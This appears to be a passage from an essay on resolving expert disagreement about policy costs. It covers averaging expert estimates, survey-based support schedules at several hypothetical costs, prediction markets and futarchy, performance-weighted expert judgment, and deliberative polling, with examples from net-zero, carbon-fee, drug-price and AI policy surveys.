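### Who decides which estimates are credible

Adding an estimate to the credible set can remove verdicts, but it can't create new ones unless options were tied. Suppose nine experts put a policy's cost between £200 and £400, a tenth puts it at £900, and people would pay £500 for it on average. The policy is worth its cost under the first nine estimates but not under the tenth, so adding the tenth leaves it without a verdict. Opponents can therefore block a verdict in a policy's favour with one very high estimate, if the analyst accepts it as credible.

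An analyst who required a rule to pass under every published estimate of the social cost of carbon could never approve one that costs money to cut emissions. A rule that cost $30 a ton, for example, would pass at all the values that Kemp and Van Doren obtained by changing only the ethical parameters, but it would fail under the few estimates in Tol's database that imply that emissions do more good than harm.

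Brunnermeier and colleagues' basic set is even wider, because it includes the beliefs of everyone involved. For net zero, it would include the public's guess of 28% of GDP. They let a planner exclude beliefs the planner knows to be wrong, which is reasonable here. But deciding where to stop excluding requires the kind of judgement about experts that the approach was supposed to avoid.

A narrow set of estimates may exclude the truth. In their paper on the no-betting test, Gilboa and colleagues point out that when people disagree, all of them may be wrong, and that a proper margin of error would usually extend beyond their estimates. If A and B could each be £50 out, the credible range becomes £150 to £450, and a policy for which people would pay £420 is no longer worth its cost under every credible estimate. Ranges do widen in practice, as the one in the retracted *Nature* paper on climate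 damage did.

### Averaging the experts instead

Averaging gives an answer except in exact ties, and a single extreme estimate changes the average but doesn't prevent an answer. If nine experts' estimates average £300 and the tenth expert says £900, the average rises to £360, and the policy people would pay £500 for still passes.

Several theorems support averaging. *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs* counts agreement only under beliefs that society considers reasonable, and even this condition is equivalent to averaging beliefs and values separately. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, derives equal weights for everyone's beliefs from a set of conditions that includes treating all individuals alike. Treating everyone alike makes sense for citizens whose interests are at stake, but less sense for experts, who may differ in how much they know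 and whose past accuracy might justify unequal weights.

Averaging can also go wrong when experts know different things. Mongin imagines an urn with many black balls and few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. Suppose one ball in ten is white and both people draw white. Each thinks there is a 10% chance that the other did too, so each gives a 10% chance that the number of white balls drawn is even. The average is also 10%. But an observer who hears both answers can work out that both people drew white, so the number is certainly even.

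The same thing could happen with costs. Suppose A and B both start from a public estimate of £200, and each discovers a different extra cost of £50. Each reports £250, so their average is also £250, but the right figure is £300. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes a related objection to the 2004 theorem of Gilboa and colleagues, which is that following unanimity on shared probabilities can conflict with what everyone would prefer after pooling their private information. An analyst should therefore find out why experts disagree before averaging their figures.

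Another objection to averaging is that the result may be a figure no expert holds. *Robust Social Planning* (Mudekereza, 2025) studies a planner who fears that every available model may be wrong. Under one common way of combining beliefs, this planner never averages and always adopts one individual's belief. But this result assumes that the planner dislikes mixtures of models and regards them as a "statistical artifact", so it can't show that planners ought to dislike them. Adopting one belief would also mean the analyst must again choose between A and B.

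Whether the complaint matters depends on how the analyst uses the average. If a policy is equally likely to cost £200 or £400, its expected cost is £300, even though the actual bill will never be £300. The analyst needs the expected cost to judge whether the policy is a good bet. *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016) offers a compromise in which society keeps a set of weighted averages instead of choosing one.

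An analyst who can't defend any particular weights can instead report the weights at which the decision would reverse. If average willingness to pay is £350, the policy is worth having on average as long as the chance that B is right is below 75%. People who can't agree on the exact chance may still agree on whether it is below 75%.

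## The case for asking about several possible costs

An analyst can find out what a policy is worth to people without choosing between A and B. The analyst asks whether they would want it if it cost £100 a year, £200, and so on, up to a figure that most people would refuse. Respondents are asked to assume each figure, called a cost scenario, without being told that it is the true cost. The policy's support schedule lists the share of respondents in favour at each cost.

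In the basic model's terms, the schedule shows what share of people have a w above each possible c. The analyst doesn't need to know b for respondents who accept the cost given in the question, because that cost replaces it. The schedule also stays useful when experts revise their estimates. After the OBR lowered its estimate of the cost of net zero, an analyst with a support schedule would only have had to look up the share at the new cost.

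Asking about one cost at a time also exposes spurious unanimity like Anna and Ben's. Only Anna says yes when the analyst asks them to suppose that the cost is low, and only Ben does when they suppose it is high. Support is 50% at either cost, whereas a poll that didn't mention the cost would have found 100%.

### Reading a support schedule

Suppose a survey finds support of 70% at a cost of £100 a year, 55% at £200, 40% at £400 and 20% at £800. Majority support must end between £200 and £400. If support falls in a straight line between those costs, it drops by 15 points over £200, or 0.075 points for each extra pound. An increase of about £67 would therefore lower support from 55% to 50%, which puts the majority threshold at about £267.

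If one expert estimates the cost at £150 and another at £250, the schedule puts support at about 63% or 51%, so a majority wants the policy whichever expert is right. If the estimates are £150 and £400, support is 63% or 40%, so whether a majority wants the policy depends on which expert is right. A's £200 and B's £400 also fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

With 500 respondents at each cost, sampling error alone means the threshold could be anywhere from about £210 to £310, a range that includes £250. The threshold also depends on the assumption that support falls in a straight line as the cost rises. Support might instead stay at 55% until £390 and then collapse, or drop to 40% just after £200. If £250 is a serious estimate, the survey should include it.

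The schedule also gives a rough figure for average willingness to pay, which the belief-neutral criterion needs. Each person's w is the highest cost at which they would say yes, so the average is the area under the schedule. The area from £0 to £800 is about £348, if support below £100 stays at 70% and nobody would need compensation to accept the policy. But the 20% who would pay £800 might have a maximum of £801 or £5,000. If they would pay £1,600 on average, the overall average rises to £508. The policy's total value would then exceed its total cost under both A's and B's estimates, although only 40% of people would want it at B's. Carson and Groves (2011), in *Incentive and information properties of preference questions*, complain that mistakes about this top end have "cursed almost all welfare estimation".

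### Support when the cost is uncertain

Now suppose the policy has an even chance of costing £100 or £400. It is easy to confuse three quantities:

- **Support at the average cost.** The average cost is £250, and the schedule gives 51% support there.
- **Average support across the costs.** Support is 70% at £100 and 40% at £400, which averages 55%.
- **Support for the gamble itself.** This is the share of people who would want the policy now, knowing that it could cost either amount.

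The first two differ because support falls faster at low costs than at high ones. Neither is a safe basis for claiming a majority. Once the true cost is known, support in a poll will be either 70% or 40%, so a government that announced 55% support would have an even chance of discovering that most people don't want the policy.

The schedule can't supply the third quantity, support for the gamble, but it does limit it to between 40% and 70%. Someone who would pay more than £400 wants the policy however the gamble turns out, and someone who wouldn't pay £100 rejects it either way. The other 30% of people have to weigh the risk. If they all judged the policy by its average cost, support would be 51%, but if even a few of them refused to risk a £400 bill, it would fall below half. Governments usually have to decide before they know the cost, so they often need this third figure, and they can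 get it only by describing the gamble to respondents and asking.

### Ways of asking

Economists have long used questions like these to value things that nobody sells, such as clean air. In *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies*, Johnston, Boyle and colleagues (2017) estimate that there were at least 7,500 such studies by 2011. They distinguish contingent valuation, which asks whether people would vote for a change at a specified cost, from choice experiments, in which people choose between alternatives that differ in several ways, usually including cost.

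The simplest design gives each respondent one cost, chosen at random. In September 2025, the polling centre AP-NORC (2025) asked Americans to suppose that Congress was about to impose a carbon fee to combat climate change, and told each respondent that the law would raise their household's monthly energy costs by $1, $10, $20, $40, $75 or $100. Support was 38% at $1, about 30% at $10 or $20, and about 20% at $75 or $100.

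Multiplying the cost by 100 only halved support, and support fell short of a majority at every cost tested. So whether the fee would cost households $10 or $20 a month doesn't affect whether most Americans would support it. Respondents could also say that they neither supported nor opposed the law, so these figures don't prove that a majority opposed it.

Support at $1 was 52% in 2021. Unlike Deltapoll's question on net zero, the American question included a cost, which was $1 in both years. If respondents accepted that figure, a change in what they expected to pay can't explain the 14-point fall. They must have come to care less about climate change, expect less from a carbon fee, or object to it for some other reason.

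An average hides most of this. In the 2026 poll, EPIC (2026), the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, reports that the average American would pay about $29 a month to combat climate change, the lowest figure so far. A minority who would pay a lot can pull up that average, so it doesn't establish broad support for a $20 fee. EPIC's *About half of Americans view climate and energy policy as very important* reports that some people consistently support even the $100 fee.

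Another design shows every respondent a list of costs, called a payment card, and asks for the highest one they would accept. This is much cheaper because it needs fewer people. Getting 500 answers at each of four costs takes 500 people with a payment card, but 2,000 if each person is asked about one cost. A payment card also gives a rough estimate of each person's w.

Respondents can also give the probability that they would vote for a policy at each cost. No survey question describes everything that matters, so someone may be unsure about a £200 policy because their vote would depend on whether their rent had gone up, and a yes or no answer would hide that doubt. In a 2010 study of how people value a reliable electricity supply, the economists Asher Blass, Saul Lach and Charles Manski therefore asked respondents for the percentage chance that they would choose each option. Someone might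 give a 60% chance of voting yes at £200 and 30% at £400. Averaging everyone's answers at each cost produces a support schedule, and the individual answers show how many people are close to changing their minds.

### A climate treaty at five different costs

In *Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation* (2012), the political scientists Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve used a choice experiment to study public support for climate treaties. YouGov surveyed 2,000 people each in France, Germany and the United Kingdom and 2,500 in the United States. Each respondent chose one treaty from each of four pairs. The treaties varied at random in six ways: the cost to the average household, how countries would share the costs, how many countries would take part, those countries' share of world emissions, who would monitor them, and the penalty for missing targets.

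The five costs ran from 0.5% to 2.5% of GDP in equal steps. Bechtel and Scheve chose them to reflect the debate among experts, including Stern's estimate that cutting emissions enough would cost about 2% of GDP and Nordhaus's argument for a lower figure in the near term. Respondents saw each cost as a monthly amount per household, with 1% of GDP shown as £30 in Britain, €56 in France, €77 in Germany and $107 in the United States.

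Raising the cost from 0.5% to 1% of GDP made people 10 percentage points less likely to choose a treaty, and raising it from 0.5% to 2% made them about 25 points less likely. So support would be about 15 points higher if the true cost were 1% rather than 2%. Bechtel and Scheve could measure this difference without choosing between Stern's discount rate and Nordhaus's.

In Britain, every extra £10 a month reduced support by 6.3 points. At that rate, the gap of £200 a year between A and B would change support by about 10 points.

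However, these figures show only how much a higher cost hurts a treaty in competition with another, not how many people would support it at each cost. Respondents had to pick one treaty from each pair, so about half of all treaties would have won even if every one had cost twice as much. To measure support, Bechtel and Scheve also asked respondents how likely they were to vote for each treaty in a referendum, on a scale from 1 to 10.

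A later version of the study appeared as *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design* (2013). Jordan (2013) reports in *A new approach to making climate treaties work*, a summary from Stanford University, that changes in design were enough to turn majority rejection into majority support in three of the four countries. In the United States, they raised support from 29% to 47%. The cost at which a treaty loses its majority therefore depends on what else is in the treaty.

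### Using forecasts that experts have really made

Some researchers tell respondents what a real expert has predicted instead of asking them to suppose something. Roth and Wohlfart (2019) did this in *How Do Expectations About the Macroeconomy Affect Personal Expectations and Behavior?* In the summer of 2017, they asked 1,124 Americans in full-time work how likely the economy was to shrink in the last quarter of the year. The median answer was 40%, while the median professional forecaster said 15%. They then told some respondents about a forecaster who put the chance at 5%, and the others about one who put it at 35%. Both forecasts came from a survey run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia.

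Respondents moved their beliefs about a third of the way towards the forecast they saw, so the 30-point gap between the forecasts produced a gap of about 10 points in beliefs. People who became more pessimistic about the economy thought they were more likely to lose their jobs and planned to spend less.

Roth and Wohlfart gave two groups different recession forecasts, so the groups differed only in the number they saw. If half the sample had received the average forecast and the other half nothing, the forecast would have changed the beliefs only of people who were already far from the average. It would also have made only one half think about recessions, and perhaps feel surer of their opinions.

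An analyst could do the same with a disputed policy by giving half the respondents A's £200 and the other half B's £400, then comparing support. If people again moved only a third of the way toward the figure they were given, the two groups' beliefs about the cost would differ by about £67 rather than £200, so the survey would need many more respondents to detect a difference in support. The advantage of this method is that it studies costs people actually believe, which may affect them differently from costs they only imagine.

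This design can also mislead people without telling them anything false. The 35% forecast came from the most pessimistic forecaster on the panel. Someone who hears only that forecast, or only B's £400, may assume that most experts agree with it. The experiment partly depends on this, since it would fail, as Roth and Wohlfart note, if respondents could work out the average forecast from the one they saw. Asking people to suppose a cost avoids the problem, because nobody claims that any expert believes it.

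### Drug prices and AI

Surveys about other policies often mention a cost without saying how large it is. In the May 2021 *KFF Health Tracking Poll*, run by the health research organisation KFF, 88% of Americans favoured letting the government negotiate drug prices (Kirzinger, Kearney and colleagues, 2021). When respondents heard that this could lead to less research into new drugs, or could limit access to newer ones, about two-thirds were opposed. Even among Democrats, support fell as low as 39%.

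A few months later, the same team got a very different result. In *The Public Weighs In On Medicare Drug Negotiations* (2021), 83% of respondents favoured negotiation at first, and 83% still did after hearing one argument on each side. The argument against was that the government would be too involved and there would be fewer new drugs. Ashley Kirzinger told KFF Health News that the second poll better represented the real debate, in which people hear both sides.

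That may be so, but neither poll shows how many people would accept the loss of new drugs in return for lower prices. In the second, the warning came from "people opposed" to negotiation, and respondents could disbelieve it. Only 6% thought drug companies needed high prices to pay for research. Respondents to the first poll weren't told how much research would be lost, so one may have imagined a few missing drugs and another the end of medical progress. To build a support schedule, pollsters would ask people whether they would support negotiation if it prevented one new drug in a hundred, as the CBO's estimate implies, and then if it prevented nearly one in five, as Philipson and Durie's does.

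Surveys on AI policy have the same gap. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks people to choose between proposed regulations that vary randomly in their purpose, in who writes them (governments or technology firms), and in whether they apply nationally or internationally, but not in cost. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,036 people for the organisation Fathom, in which support for international cooperation on AI fell from 47% to 34% if the United States would have to cede control. The survey also tested reactions to higher costs for taxpayers, which is closer to a support schedule, but an analyst who wants to know whether Americans would accept a one-year delay in AI at $560 or $6,000 a person needs answers at those amounts.

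Researchers do vary amounts when they study AI products. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), each respondent made six choices between two AI assistants, with the option of taking neither. The assistants differed at random in their monthly price and in three other respects: whether human reviewers read conversations, whether the company used them to train its models, and whether answers contained sponsored content. The study models the appeal of each assistant as

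V = β_review × Review + β_train × Train + β_ads × Ads + β_price × Price

Review, Train and Ads are 1 if the assistant has that feature and 0 if it doesn't. The chance that someone picks an assistant is exp(V) divided by the sum of exp(V) over all the options. Dividing β_review by β_price gives the monthly price increase that would put people off as much as human review does. This was $11.20, compared with $6.46 for sponsored answers and $2.97 for training. A similar experiment on AI policy could vary the cost to each household and how much the policy reduces risk.

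### When the costs shown change the answers

People who see several costs for the same policy may draw conclusions from them. Suppose an analyst asks our respondent, whose w is £300, about a cost of £100 and then about £250. The respondent may say no to £250, even though the policy would still be a good deal, because the first question led them to think the government could do it for £100. The analyst would conclude that w is below £250. If the £250 question had come first, the same person might have said yes to both. Carson and Groves add that other respondents may average the costs they see, or ignore very high and very low ones.

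This is rational, because if a survey could influence policy, respondents have a reason to use their answers to get the policy they want at the price they want. Economists call a question incentive compatible if telling the truth is always the respondent's best strategy. A single yes-or-no question about a public policy can be incentive compatible, but only if respondents think that their answers might affect the decision and that they would have to pay. A series of questions about different costs usually can't be made incentive compatible.

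This favours giving each respondent a single cost, though that requires a larger sample. A researcher who can't afford one could ask everyone about several costs in random order, build the schedule from each person's first answer alone, and use the later answers as a check. Payment cards are less risky than they might seem. Carson and Groves suspect that a long list of prices leaves people unsure what the policy would cost, which gives them less reason to aim for a particular price. They expect payment cards to produce estimates of w that are only a little too low.

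They also offer some evidence that people's answers to questions about imaginary costs are useful. Surveys greatly overestimate how much people will voluntarily give to a cause, but in the few cases where researchers could compare a survey with a real referendum on the same question, the results were close. A policy that everyone has to pay for is more like the referendum than like voluntary giving.

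Long surveys also tire people. Bechtel and Scheve found that respondents who paid more attention to the survey reacted somewhat more strongly to cost, so tired respondents may react less. How much this matters depends on what people do when they stop paying attention. If a fifth of respondents in the earlier example had answered at random, support would have been 66% instead of 70% at £100 and 26% instead of 20% at £800, but the majority threshold would still have been £267. If that fifth had said yes to everything, support at £400 would have been 52% instead of 40%, and the policy would have seemed to have majority support under both A's and B's estimates.

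### What a high cost suggests about the policy

A respondent may also take the cost as a clue to what the policy does. Bechtel and Scheve point out that one climate treaty may cost more than another because it aims for deeper cuts in emissions or uses less efficient methods. If respondents assume that a more expensive treaty achieves more, they will accept a high cost more readily, and the schedule will fall too slowly. The schedule will fall too fast if they assume that such a treaty is wasteful or unfair.

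The American carbon fee question doesn't specify how much the fee would reduce emissions, so someone who hears $100 could reasonably expect a bigger reduction than someone who hears $1. But when A and B disagree about a policy, they have in mind the same policy with the same effects, so the question has to hold those effects constant to measure how much their disagreement matters. It could specify how far emissions will fall regardless of the cost, and explain that the cost is uncertain because nobody knows the future price of gas.

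Policies also differ in who pays, as well as in how much they cost. *Fighting Climate Change* (Dechezleprêtre, Fabre and colleagues, 2022) surveyed more than 40,000 people in 20 countries. Support for climate policies depended on whether people thought a policy would reduce emissions, how it would affect poorer households, and whether their own household would gain or lose. Two policies that cost the average household £200 could therefore have very different levels of support. In Bechtel and Scheve's experiment, people were 5 to 7 percentage points more likely to choose a treaty if countries paid in proportion to their current emissions than if only rich countries paid.

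Support also depends on what other countries pay. ECONtribute, a German research cluster, describes a later study in which raising the monthly cost to German households from €39 to €77 reduced support by seven points if carbon prices stayed low abroad, but by only about five points if other industrialised countries also imposed high costs.

No survey can ask about every combination. The features in Bechtel and Scheve's experiment make 2,880 possible treaties, and their 8,500 respondents made 68,000 judgments, an average of only about 24 per treaty. Bechtel and Scheve therefore estimated the average effect of each feature, not the support for each treaty. An analyst who mainly wants to know whether an expert dispute matters can keep the number of combinations manageable by varying only what the experts disagree about and describing everything else the same way to everyone.

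### Choosing the costs and making the decision

Someone still has to choose which costs to ask about, but with this method one very high figure can't prevent a verdict, as it can under the belief-neutral criterion. If each respondent sees only one cost, adding a £900 scenario doesn't change the answers at £200 or £400.

A range that is too narrow does more harm. If the survey in the example had stopped at £200, a majority would have supported the policy at every cost it mentioned, and a campaigner could have reported that most people supported the policy whatever it cost. The American survey had the opposite problem, since support was already below half at its lowest cost. Asking about a fee that cost households nothing would have shown how many people reject the fee for reasons other than their energy bills.

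It makes sense for the range of costs to start below the lowest serious estimate and go well above the highest, because all the experts may be wrong. A small pilot survey can show roughly where support crosses 50%, and the full survey can include more costs around that point. A and B could also each nominate some of the costs, so that neither could complain that the survey left out their estimate. But Carson and Groves warn that people who find a cost incredible will answer as if it were whatever cost they think is realistic, so a scenario of £5,000 a year may reveal very little about what people would want at £5,000.

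A support schedule can't show whether the policy will cost £150 or £400, so a government still has to judge how likely each cost is. But that judgement can be less precise than before, because majority support depends only on whether the cost will be above or below £267. If one expert gives a 10% chance that it will be above £267 and another gives 40%, both still think it more likely than not that a majority would want the policy once the cost was known.

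The schedule also helps a government decide which factual disputes are worth paying to resolve. Suppose uncertainty about the price of wind turbines means the policy could cost anywhere from £150 to £250, while uncertainty about the price of installing heat pumps means it could cost anywhere from £150 to £400. Better research on heat pumps could change whether a majority wants the policy, but research on turbines wouldn't. If average willingness to pay is £348, whether the policy is worth its total cost also depends on the price of heat pumps. If the average is £508, the policy is worth its total cost anywhere in either range, but majority support still depends on the price of heat pumps.

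## The case for letting an agreed procedure set the estimate

If A and B can't agree on what a policy will cost, they may still be able to agree on how to estimate it. They could choose a method before either knows the result, and commit to using whatever figure it produces. Neither would have to trust the other's judgement, because the estimate's authority would come from the method they had both agreed to.

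Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, call this "rational consensus". Members of the group don't have to believe the figure, but anyone who later wants to reject it has to show that the method broke some condition that a scientific method should meet.

### Betting on the cost

In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2007) proposes futarchy, a system in which elected representatives define national welfare and betting markets determine which policies would increase it. An analyst correcting beliefs about cost needs only the betting markets, because the survey respondents supply the values.

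A market in the cost of a policy could work like this:

1. A and B agree on what to measure, such as the average household's spending on energy and related taxes in 2032, and on an office to measure it.
2. An exchange creates a contract that will pay £1 for every £100 of that spending.
3. The exchange opens two markets in the contract. It will cancel every trade in the adoption market if the government rejects the policy, and every trade in the rejection market if the government adopts it.
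4. People buy if they think the price is too low and sell if they think it is too high. Suppose the price settles at £23 in the adoption market and £20.50 in the rejection market. Traders then expect households to spend £2,300 with the policy and £2,050 without it.
5. The difference, £250, is the market's estimate of what the policy costs.
6. When the government decides, the exchange returns the money in one market. It pays out in the other once the office has measured spending in 2032.

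If A accepts the £2,050 but still thinks the policy will cost only £200, A can expect to profit by selling in the adoption market. People who know little about energy will either stay out or lose money, so the price should come to reflect the views of those who know most. Hanson's *Futarchy* argues that putting experts in charge wouldn't work as well, because they might serve their own interests and would soon stop being the people who know most.

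Hanson collects evidence that markets forecast well. They came closer than opinion polls to US presidential election results in 451 of 596 comparisons, and beat Hewlett Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales six of eight times. But bets on elections and printer sales settle within months. Hanson also acknowledges that no study had compared markets with academic-style institutions, which produce most estimates of what climate policy costs.

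### When a conditional price misleads

Suppose every trader knows that the policy would add £200 to household spending. Without it, households will spend £2,400 if gas is expensive and £1,800 if gas is cheap, and the two prices are equally likely. The government will learn the gas price before it decides whether to adopt the policy. It has a 75% chance of adopting it if gas is expensive and a 25% chance if gas is cheap.

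Adoption is now a sign that gas is expensive. Traders should expect households to spend £2,450 if the government adopts the policy and £1,950 if it doesn't, so the two prices imply a cost of £500, even though nobody in the market believes that figure.

The error can also go the other way. If the policy is equally likely to cost £200 or £400, and the government will adopt it only after learning that it costs £200, traders in the adoption market can ignore the £400 case. They will price the policy at £200, though its expected cost is £300.

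The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that letting the market make the decision doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an organiser will flip whichever of two coins has the higher-priced contract, and pay $1 for heads. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Coin A is the better bet, but traders will pay more for coin B if they expect to learn its nature before the market closes. If it turns out to be the tails coin, its price will collapse, the organiser will flip coin A instead, and they will get their money back. In a later experiment with a version of this setup, traders bid coin B far above coin A before learning which kind it was.

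Hanson replies in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that this happens only when information arrives after the price is taken and before the decision. The remedy is to take the price just before the decision and to let people who know what the government knows trade too. In the gas example, if the government published its forecast before trading began, both prices would reflect the same forecast and the difference would be £200 again.

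That works when the price feeds straight into the decision. But an analyst who wants to correct people's beliefs has to take the price, run a survey, and then wait for the government to act, and news about gas could arrive in the meantime. Another remedy is to make some decisions at random. *Decision Selection Bias*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, describes rolling two dice and, if both show one, tossing a coin to decide the policy. Prices for that case alone would show the policy's effect. But the exchange would cancel 35 trades out of 36, so traders would have little reason to study the question, and few governments would pass a net-zero law on a coin toss. The post also makes a less drastic suggestion, to reject a random 5% of the changes that the market approves, but this ensures a good estimate only of what happens without the policy.

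### Distant costs and thin trading

A contract on damage in 2100 would pay out after most of today's traders had died. Hanson suggests covering the next twenty years directly and using the official estimate at the end of that period for everything later. Traders could also hold their stakes in shares of an index fund, so that waiting wouldn't cost them the return on their money. These arrangements make a long bet practical, but relying on a later official estimate means traders are partly forecasting what a future government's statisticians will say, and if those statisticians use B's model, the contract will pay as though B were right.

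Some researchers have designed markets that settle without anyone observing the outcome. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) concludes that such markets reward honesty only if traders have a common prior, meaning they would hold the same beliefs if they had the same information. A and B may not have a common prior, since experts can disagree about whether a heatwave slows growth permanently even when they have the same data.

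No market can settle the ethical parameters in the social cost of carbon, because no event could prove a bet on ρ right or wrong. Someone would have to set the discount rate before trading started.

A market with few traders might also produce a poor price by accident, or because a campaigner paid to move it. Hanson replies that a market with influence over important policy won't stay small. If an oil company buys contracts to make net zero look expensive, better-informed traders can profit by trading against it, and their trades should push the price back. This depends on other traders noticing. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) points out that if markets are inefficient, even random trades could have a lasting effect on the price.

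### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

Roger Cooke's method, called the classical model, gives more weight to experts who have shown that they can judge how much they know. The analyst asks A and B about the policy's cost, and also asks them test questions from their field with answers that are already on record or soon will be. For net zero, the analyst might ask for the price of wind power in a recent auction or the average bill for installing a heat pump last year. For each quantity, the experts give a median and a range that they think has a 90% chance of containing the true value.

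If an expert judges uncertainty perfectly, 5% of the true answers should fall below the range in the long run, 45% between its bottom and the median, 45% between the median and its top, and 5% above it. Call these shares pᵢ, and the shares that the expert actually gets sᵢ. For N questions, the analyst calculates

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

and works out how likely a perfect judge would be to get a result at least this high by chance. That probability is the accuracy score. A separate informativeness score rewards narrow ranges, since an expert could otherwise do well by saying that everything will cost between £1 and £1 million. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts below a minimum accuracy get no weight.

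Suppose A and B answer ten test questions, and B's ranges are about half as wide as A's, which roughly doubles B's informativeness:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| True answers below the range | 0 | 2 |
| In the lower part | 5 | 3 |
| In the upper part | 4 | 3 |
| Above the range | 1 | 2 |
| Accuracy score | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Informativeness score | 1 | 2 |
| Product | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| Weight | 77% | 23% |

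Four out of ten answers fall outside B's ranges, when only about one should. If A's expected cost is £200 and B's is £400, the weighted figure is £246, compared with £300 under equal weights. In the previous section's support schedule, most people wanted the policy only if it cost less than about £267, so the choice of weights would decide whether it had majority support. A minimum accuracy of 0.15 would exclude B and give a figure of £200.

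Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, tested the method on 49 studies with 530 experts. They set the weights using 80% of the test questions in each study and scored the results on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 studies when scored on accuracy multiplied by informativeness. On accuracy alone they did worse, averaging 0.43 against 0.54, so their advantage came from giving narrower ranges.

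The three researchers also compared how well the methods produce a single estimate. Averaging the experts' medians gave a typical error 1.65 times as large as using performance weights, and 1.46 times as large as combining the experts' full probability distributions with equal weights. By those figures, combining the distributions with equal weights instead of performance weights increases the error by only about 13%. Most of the improvement over averaging medians comes from asking experts how uncertain they are, which A and B could agree to do without deciding which of them is better.

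Experts do differ in skill, though. Cooke and his co-authors tested this by shuffling the answers among the experts on each panel 1,000 times. If the experts differed only by luck, the real panel's average accuracy should have beaten 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three studies, but it did so in 20.

Earlier tests were less favourable. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report that one researcher found performance weights ahead in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance, and that two others found a significant advantage in one analysis but not in a larger one. Colson and Cooke think those tests, which left out one question at a time, were biased against performance weights. They may be right, but Cooke invented the method, so more tests by other researchers would be useful.

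The method also needs test questions that resemble the real one. Questions about past prices are a reasonable test for experts estimating the cost of heat pumps in 2035, but nobody can look up how earlier economies coped with 3°C of warming. Cooke and Goossens say that analysts who can't find relevant test questions should replace the goal of rational consensus with another, such as describing the range of expert opinion. They also restrict the method to things someone could in principle measure, which rules out ρ and η.

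### Letting the public hear both sides

James Fishkin's Deliberative Polls give the disputed evidence to a sample of the public and survey them before and after they discuss it. Advisers from opposing sides check the briefing material, and participants rate each proposal from 0 to 10 both times. Organisers have done this more than 150 times in 50 countries, according to the Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*

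The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes how, in October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed proposals in Colorado's law on AI systems that make decisions about consumers. The lab compared them with control groups, which matters because news about AI could change opinions between two surveys without any deliberation. The samples were small. For a share near 50%, sampling error is about 7 percentage points either way for the national group and 14 for Colorado, so only a large difference between the two groups would be meaningful.

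Balanced material doesn't settle a disputed cost. Advisers who side with A or B would probably accept a briefing that gave both £200 and £400, with the reasons for each, but neither side would accept one that gave only the other's figure. Participants would then form their own estimates, as in any survey, though after hearing better arguments. An analyst who wanted a single figure could take the median of their estimates at the end. That figure would have some democratic authority, but 200 people who have spent a weekend on energy prices may still know less than either expert.

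There is some evidence that people respond to the quality of what they hear. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) finds that support expressed during discussion strongly predicts how a group's opinion will move. The link is stronger when speakers justify their views well, but not when their arguments are new. But people may also be following the group's mood, and a persuasive argument for £200 can still be wrong.

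### Who sets up the procedure

The regress objection is that every procedure moves the dispute back a step. Someone has to decide what the market will measure, which test questions the experts will answer, or who will advise on the briefing. If A and B distrust each other, they may fight over those decisions instead.

Markets are open to undue influence even though anyone can trade. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025), which discusses online organisations run by member vote, warns that a handful of parties may determine a market's exact form and the values built into it, even if members approve it in a routine vote. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes ways someone proposing a policy could raise the price that favours it without improving the policy, and concludes that markets still need human reviewers. Hanson's answer is to start with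 very strict rules and let markets approve looser ones. For example, the founding rule might accept only a price difference that lasts a year, and traders could use it to adopt a rule that accepts one lasting a week. This leaves people fewer decisions to make at the start, but they still have to choose the founding rule and define welfare.

When experts are weighted by their scores on test questions, the choice of questions can greatly change the weight each expert receives. In a 2018 study of melting ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 test questions. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi recalculated the weights for all 560 ways of using 13 of the 16. Eight experts received some weight in at least one version, and seven of those eight had no weight in some versions and all of it in others. An organiser who knew the experts well could therefore decide which expert controlled the result by choosing which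 three questions to drop.

Deliberation has a similar weakness. Opposing advisers can correct a slanted briefing, but they can do little about a question that isn't on the agenda. Stanford CDDRL describes forums that Stanford runs with AI companies to discuss AI agents. Participants could give thoughtful answers about how much freedom agents should have to spend a user's money without anyone asking them whether they would accept slower progress in return for more safety.

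### Whether a procedure is easier to agree on than a number

If A and B have to choose between £200 and £400, both know which figure helps their side. But they may have no idea who would score better on a set of ten test questions, so each has a reason to pick fair ones. According to Cooke and Goossens, experts find it easiest to agree on how to represent the range of views in their group, harder to agree on a single probability distribution, and hardest to agree on a number.

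This advantage shrinks when people can guess the result. If A has spent a career on wind power and B on home heating, each will want questions from their own field. In the ice sheet study, agreeing on the best test questions took longer than writing them. A market's result is harder to guess, but an energy company with enough money might expect to benefit from using one, and its opponents would know that.

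So procedures can still be useful despite the regress objection. A dispute about whether to include a question on heat pumps is narrower than a dispute about the cost of net zero, and A and B can settle it by each choosing half the questions. But the people who might reject the result have to agree to the procedure beforehand. The official US figure for the social cost of carbon also came from a procedure, but a new administration that hadn't committed to that procedure told agencies to stop using the figure.

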